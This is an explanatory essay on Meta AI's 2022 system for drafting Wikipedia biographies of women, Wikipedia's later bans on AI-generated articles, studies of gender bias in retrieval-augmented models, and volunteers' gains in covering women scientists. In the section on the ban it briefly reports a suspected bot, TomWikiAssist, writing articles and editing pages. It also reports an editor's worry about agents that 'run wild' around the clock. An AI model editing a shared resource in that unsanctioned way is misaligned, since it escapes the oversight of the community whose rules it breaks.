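Fan made the case for AI-written drafts in March 2022, in the post on Meta AI's website that announced the system. Finding sources, compiling a bibliography and writing the text take a lot of work. Fan named two volunteers, Jess Wade and Penny Richards, who had written thousands of women's biographies, and argued that the web held "a trove of information" about other women whose achievements had been forgotten. A program could search it and produce a first draft with citations, which an editor could then fact-check and expand. Fan hoped the approach would one day help editors create "many thousands" of biographies, and eventually let people without expertise write accurate articles with little editing.

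This argument doesn't depend on how good the drafts were in 2022. Meta released the model and the women's test set so that other researchers could improve on them, and text models have improved greatly since. Even a poor draft comes with a list of web pages about the person. The newcomers at Tripodi's edit-a-thon, who spent a day on part of one article, could have used such a list even if they discarded the draft.

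The argument depends on the evidence being available, and the post is inconsistent about whether it is. It describes a trove of information but later refers to "very few web-based locations" that could serve as evidence. Both statements can be true of different women, but Fan gave no estimate of how many of the missing women have enough written about them online.

Fan also told VentureBeat (2022) that projects such as Women in Red had not addressed the bias that enters when people first gather material. Her point about the volunteers' limits is fair, but the system had the same limits because it drew on the same web.

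### The paper's cautions

In the paper, Fan and Gardent advise against deploying any kind of text generation on Wikipedia, because the technology is still being actively researched. This is technically compatible with Fan's proposal, since an editor could check a draft before any of it appeared on Wikipedia. But Meta AI left the advice out of its post and wrote that the model "automatically creates high-quality biographical articles". Gardent was blunter in the VentureBeat interview, saying that long generated text sounds natural but is "full of contradictions and redundancies" and can be factually very wrong.

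The paper's ethical concerns include the bias of web sources and the restriction to English. Gardent told VentureBeat that the goal should be a system that draws on many languages at once.

The caution about privacy deserves more attention than it gets. A generated biography can collect scattered reports of events that a person would prefer people to forget on one easily found page. Fan and Gardent note that the press is far more likely to report intimate details, such as plastic surgery, about celebrities who are women or transgender. Meta AI's post cites a 2015 study which found the word "divorced" four times as often in women's biographies as in men's. Training a system to imitate existing biographies does not teach it to leave such details out, and if a woman has little other coverage, these details may be most of what the system finds.

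Fan and Gardent acknowledge that their test set covers only women, so it leaves out non-binary people, among others. Wikipedia does not ask the subjects of its articles to state their gender, and an article may be out of date if a person's name or gender has changed.

### Reactions to the release

Public accounts of the research left out most of these reservations. Meta's *Generating Biographies of Marginalized Groups*, a shorter announcement for the general public, does not mention hallucination. Axios' *Meta researcher using AI to address Wikipedia's gender gap* attributed the claim about high-quality articles to the company and gave no error rates.

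Women in Red does not appear to have responded publicly. One early critic posted *Meta wants to use AI to write Wikipedia articles* on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in the risks of AI. The critic predicted that the model would make it easier to flood Wikipedia with false text plausible enough to escape a full check. The critic also feared that marketing companies would plant false information online for the model to find, and thought it foolish to release the model openly.

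The first fear proved largely right, although there is no sign that Fan and Gardent's model was responsible. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could produce an article that looked encyclopedic without knowing how to run research software.

### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

English Wikipedia's editors began working on a policy for AI-written text in 2023. At first they considered a complete ban too harsh, because AI tools saved some of them time. Researchers at Princeton University later estimated that AI had written about 5% of some 3,000 articles created in August 2024.

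In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors extended speedy deletion to articles suspected of being AI-written, so an administrator can remove one without the usual week of discussion. Signs of AI writing include invented references and sentences that are plainly a chatbot's reply to its user. During the debate, a volunteer who reviews new articles complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

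Then, in late 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using AI to generate new articles from scratch, which was the use Fan had proposed. The better-known ban followed in March 2026. According to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, many editors saw the 2025 guideline as a placeholder.

The March ban also covers existing articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the new text, which prohibits using large language models "to generate or rewrite article content" because the results often violate Wikipedia's core content policies. There are two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, and may accept them after review if the model adds no content. They may also use a model to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

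Workload was another reason for the ban. The editor who proposed it told Adair that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and do more damage than any human editor. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited other pages.

Reports of the vote count differ. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles* gives it as 40 to 2, and Gadget Review's *Wikipedia Editors Fire Back at AI Slop with AI-Generated Content Ban* as 44 to 2. Both counts show a large majority but few voters. German Wikipedia's vote a month earlier was larger and much closer. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports 208 votes for a ban and 108 against. The German ban also covers discussion pages and makes exceptions for translation and research.

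English Wikipedia tightened enforcement in September 2026 by adding a filter that looks for citations copied from AI tools and a warning that appears when somebody pastes in text containing a chatbot's hidden data. The ban was still in force in late October, when IBTimes UK interviewed a volunteer who helps enforce it (*English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, 2026).

### What editors may still use AI for

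As 404 Media quotes it, the ban applies to a generated draft even if an editor has checked every sentence, because it concerns how the text was produced. This rules out the central part of Fan's proposal, the draft that a person corrects and publishes. The retrieval half falls outside the ban, since an editor who asks a model for newspaper profiles of a zoologist, reads them and writes the article unaided has not used the model to generate content. Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May 2026, and according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026), it lets editors use AI to find reliable sources.

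The exception for translation could also help. A woman with a good article in German or Spanish may have none in English, and a bilingual editor can now produce one quickly. But translation can only spread biographies that already exist, and other language editions also have too few about women.

The main difficulty is still checking generated text against its sources. Wiki Education, which supports students who write for Wikipedia, ran all the new articles from its courses since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 articles, about 6%. The organisation advises newcomers not to paste in generated text, because the claims often do not match the cited sources, but encourages them to use AI to find sources and gaps in articles.

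Better models have not removed the problem. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) describes a panel where Sage Ross, the organization's chief technology officer, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources. In Ross's experience, they usually fail when they have to link a particular claim to a particular source, a weakness the 2022 system shared. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian on the panel, had checked passages in students' work that the AI detector Pangram had flagged, and said that every one failed Wikipedia's standard in some way. He looked only at flagged passages from one teacher's courses, so his experience doesn't show how a skilled editor would do with a good model.

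Wunsch also said that chatbots favor free web pages over authoritative books and scholarship behind paywalls. This matters more for biographies of women than for most articles, because the careers of some women without a Wikipedia biography were covered mainly in print. An editor who relies on a chatbot to find sources may wrongly conclude that none exist.

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, takes a similar view of what AI is good for. In *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, Kitson (2026) quotes him as saying that newer models hallucinate less but that the problem remains "very, very bad". Wales suggested that AI agents could instead alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss (InternetUA, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*, 2026). Such an agent could alert Women in Red to a newspaper profile that makes a woman notable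 enough for an article.

### Whether retrieval and current models add gender bias

Fan and Gardent warned that bias in web sources would affect the drafts, but they did not measure the effect. Later researchers tested a simpler version of the claim, using multiple-choice questions and short passages instead of biographies.

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) used BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. A question might ask whether a man or a woman in a story is bad at maths when the story does not say. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that keeps choosing the woman is biased. The researchers let each model retrieve documents before answering. Every model showed more gender bias when the documents contained stereotypes and less when the documents contradicted them. Large models trained to follow instructions were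 less biased initially, but stereotyped documents still made them substantially more biased.

The collections in that experiment were deliberately one-sided. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) used ordinary text and had a more encouraging result, with retrieval consistently reducing the measured bias. Its two collections were WikiText-103, which consists of Wikipedia articles rated Good or Featured, and C4, a cleaned-up part of Common Crawl, the archive that Fan and Gardent's system searched. Answers with more male-leaning wording tended to have higher bias scores, with correlations of 0.70 for WikiText-103 and 0.66 for C4.

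The two results are consistent if a model's output moves towards the documents it retrieves, so that retrieval reduces stereotyping when those documents are less stereotyped than the model and increases it when they are more so. This is only mildly reassuring for biographies of women, because C4 is a broad mixture of web pages, while a search for one actress may return mostly pages about her marriages.

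The choice of pages also affects bias, and developers can change it. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) builds on earlier work showing that, when a system retrieves a single document, bias in its output rises linearly with bias in the vectors used for the search. The paper extends this to systems that retrieve several documents, where a document's influence also depends on its position in the list, and uses that to reduce the bias. Fan and Gardent trained their retrieval module to favour sentences that help to reproduce existing Wikipedia articles. If those articles dwell on women's husbands, the module would learn to favour sentences about husbands, but no one has tested whether it did.

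Fan also claimed that models absorb biased wording from their training data. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to testing this because it had a current model write essays about the men and women described in biographies. It then measured the share of sentences with "agentic" language, which presents a person as acting and achieving things. Each figure below is the average of 400 essays.

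| Instructions to the model | Essays about men | Essays about women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 |
| Biased | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 |

With neutral instructions, the model's use of agentic language did not differ much between women and men, and the difference, about 1.6 times its standard error, could easily be chance. Instructions that pushed the model towards gender stereotypes halved the agentic language about women but hardly changed the figure for men. Agentic language is only one measure of bias, so an essay could score well on it and still give a paragraph to the subject's divorce.

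None of these experiments measures whether current models make more factual errors about women than about men. There is related evidence that language models, when they can't search, recognise the names of women researchers less often than those of men, and do worse on researchers from Africa, Asia and Latin America. This resembles the pattern in Fan and Gardent's scores, and Wikipedia may be part of the cause, since developers train models on its text. A missing biography could then make it harder for an AI system to write about a woman, as well as for a reader to look her up.

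### What human editors achieved

Volunteers kept writing biographies while researchers worked on these systems, and the best evidence of their success comes from biology. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar listed all 5,825 tenured and tenure-track biology professors at 146 leading research universities in the United States and searched English Wikipedia for each one. Dolan (2026) reports in *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* that 197 of the 2,104 women (9.36%) had a biography in 2024, compared with 278 of the 3,721 men (7.47%). Women were 25% more likely to have one. Men were significantly better covered until 2018, and the difference reversed in 2022.

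According to Bayer and Czarking0's *Women in blue?*, a review in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, editors affiliated with Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015. Students on university courses wrote another 13. Without the 78, only 119 of the women (5.7%) would have had a biography, a lower percentage than for men. Other editors would probably have written some of the 78 eventually, so this overstates the project's effect, but the reversal is hard to explain without Women in Red.

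The difference was largest among full professors, where 19.42% of women and 12.66% of men had a biography, and almost absent among assistant professors. The women's biographies were also longer than those of men with similar research records, and readers viewed them about as often.

The women with biographies had fewer publications and citations than the men, and shorter careers. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar conclude that men now need a stronger research record to get an article. The averages alone don't establish this. Women in these departments publish less on average, so those with articles could have lower averages even if editors applied the same standard to everyone. For a better test, the researchers compared professors with similar records by sorting them into 13 groups by h-index, which combines how much a scientist has published with how often others cite it. Women were significantly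 more likely than men to have a biography in the nine groups with the highest scores, and about equally likely in the rest.

This supports the conclusion, at least for well-cited biologists. The women may still pass Wikipedia's test of notability, because a professor can also qualify through awards or press coverage. The result may mean that volunteers have searched harder for notable women, and that many notable men still lack articles. The study also covers only people who still held their posts in 2024, so its figures for earlier years leave out professors who had retired or moved by then.

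A study by Lina Spagert, Zeynep İnal and Elke Wolf points the same way. They surveyed 1,839 professors in Germany and checked which of them had an article on German Wikipedia. Bayer and Czarking0 report a coefficient of 0.340 for women, which means women's odds of having an article were about 40% higher than those of comparable men (*e* to the power 0.340 is about 1.40). The advantage appeared only in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A professor's publication count made no detectable difference, and press coverage made a small one. Professors who were active on social media or had wide professional networks were more likely to have a biography. The study covers survey respondents at a single point in time, so it can't show whether editing campaigns produced the advantage.

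The people in both studies are unusually easy to write about. A professor at a research university has a staff page, a publication record and often some press coverage, and many campaigns have focused on women in science. The results provide little evidence about the women in Africa and Asia for whom Fan and Gardent's system did worst.

Women's share of biographies has hardly changed. The Signpost (2025) put it at roughly 20% on English Wikipedia in July 2025. In October 2026, bdnews24.com's *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia’s gender gap* (2026) reported a Wikimedia Foundation estimate of 19%, without specifying whether it covered only the English edition. The two figures may not count the same articles, so the small difference between them does not show a decline.

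Women's share of biographies changes slowly because Wikipedia already has so many biographies of men. Based on Huq and Ciampaglia's 2023 totals, raising it by one percentage point would take about 25,000 new biographies of women, even if nobody wrote another one about a man. Reaching half would take about 1.2 million.
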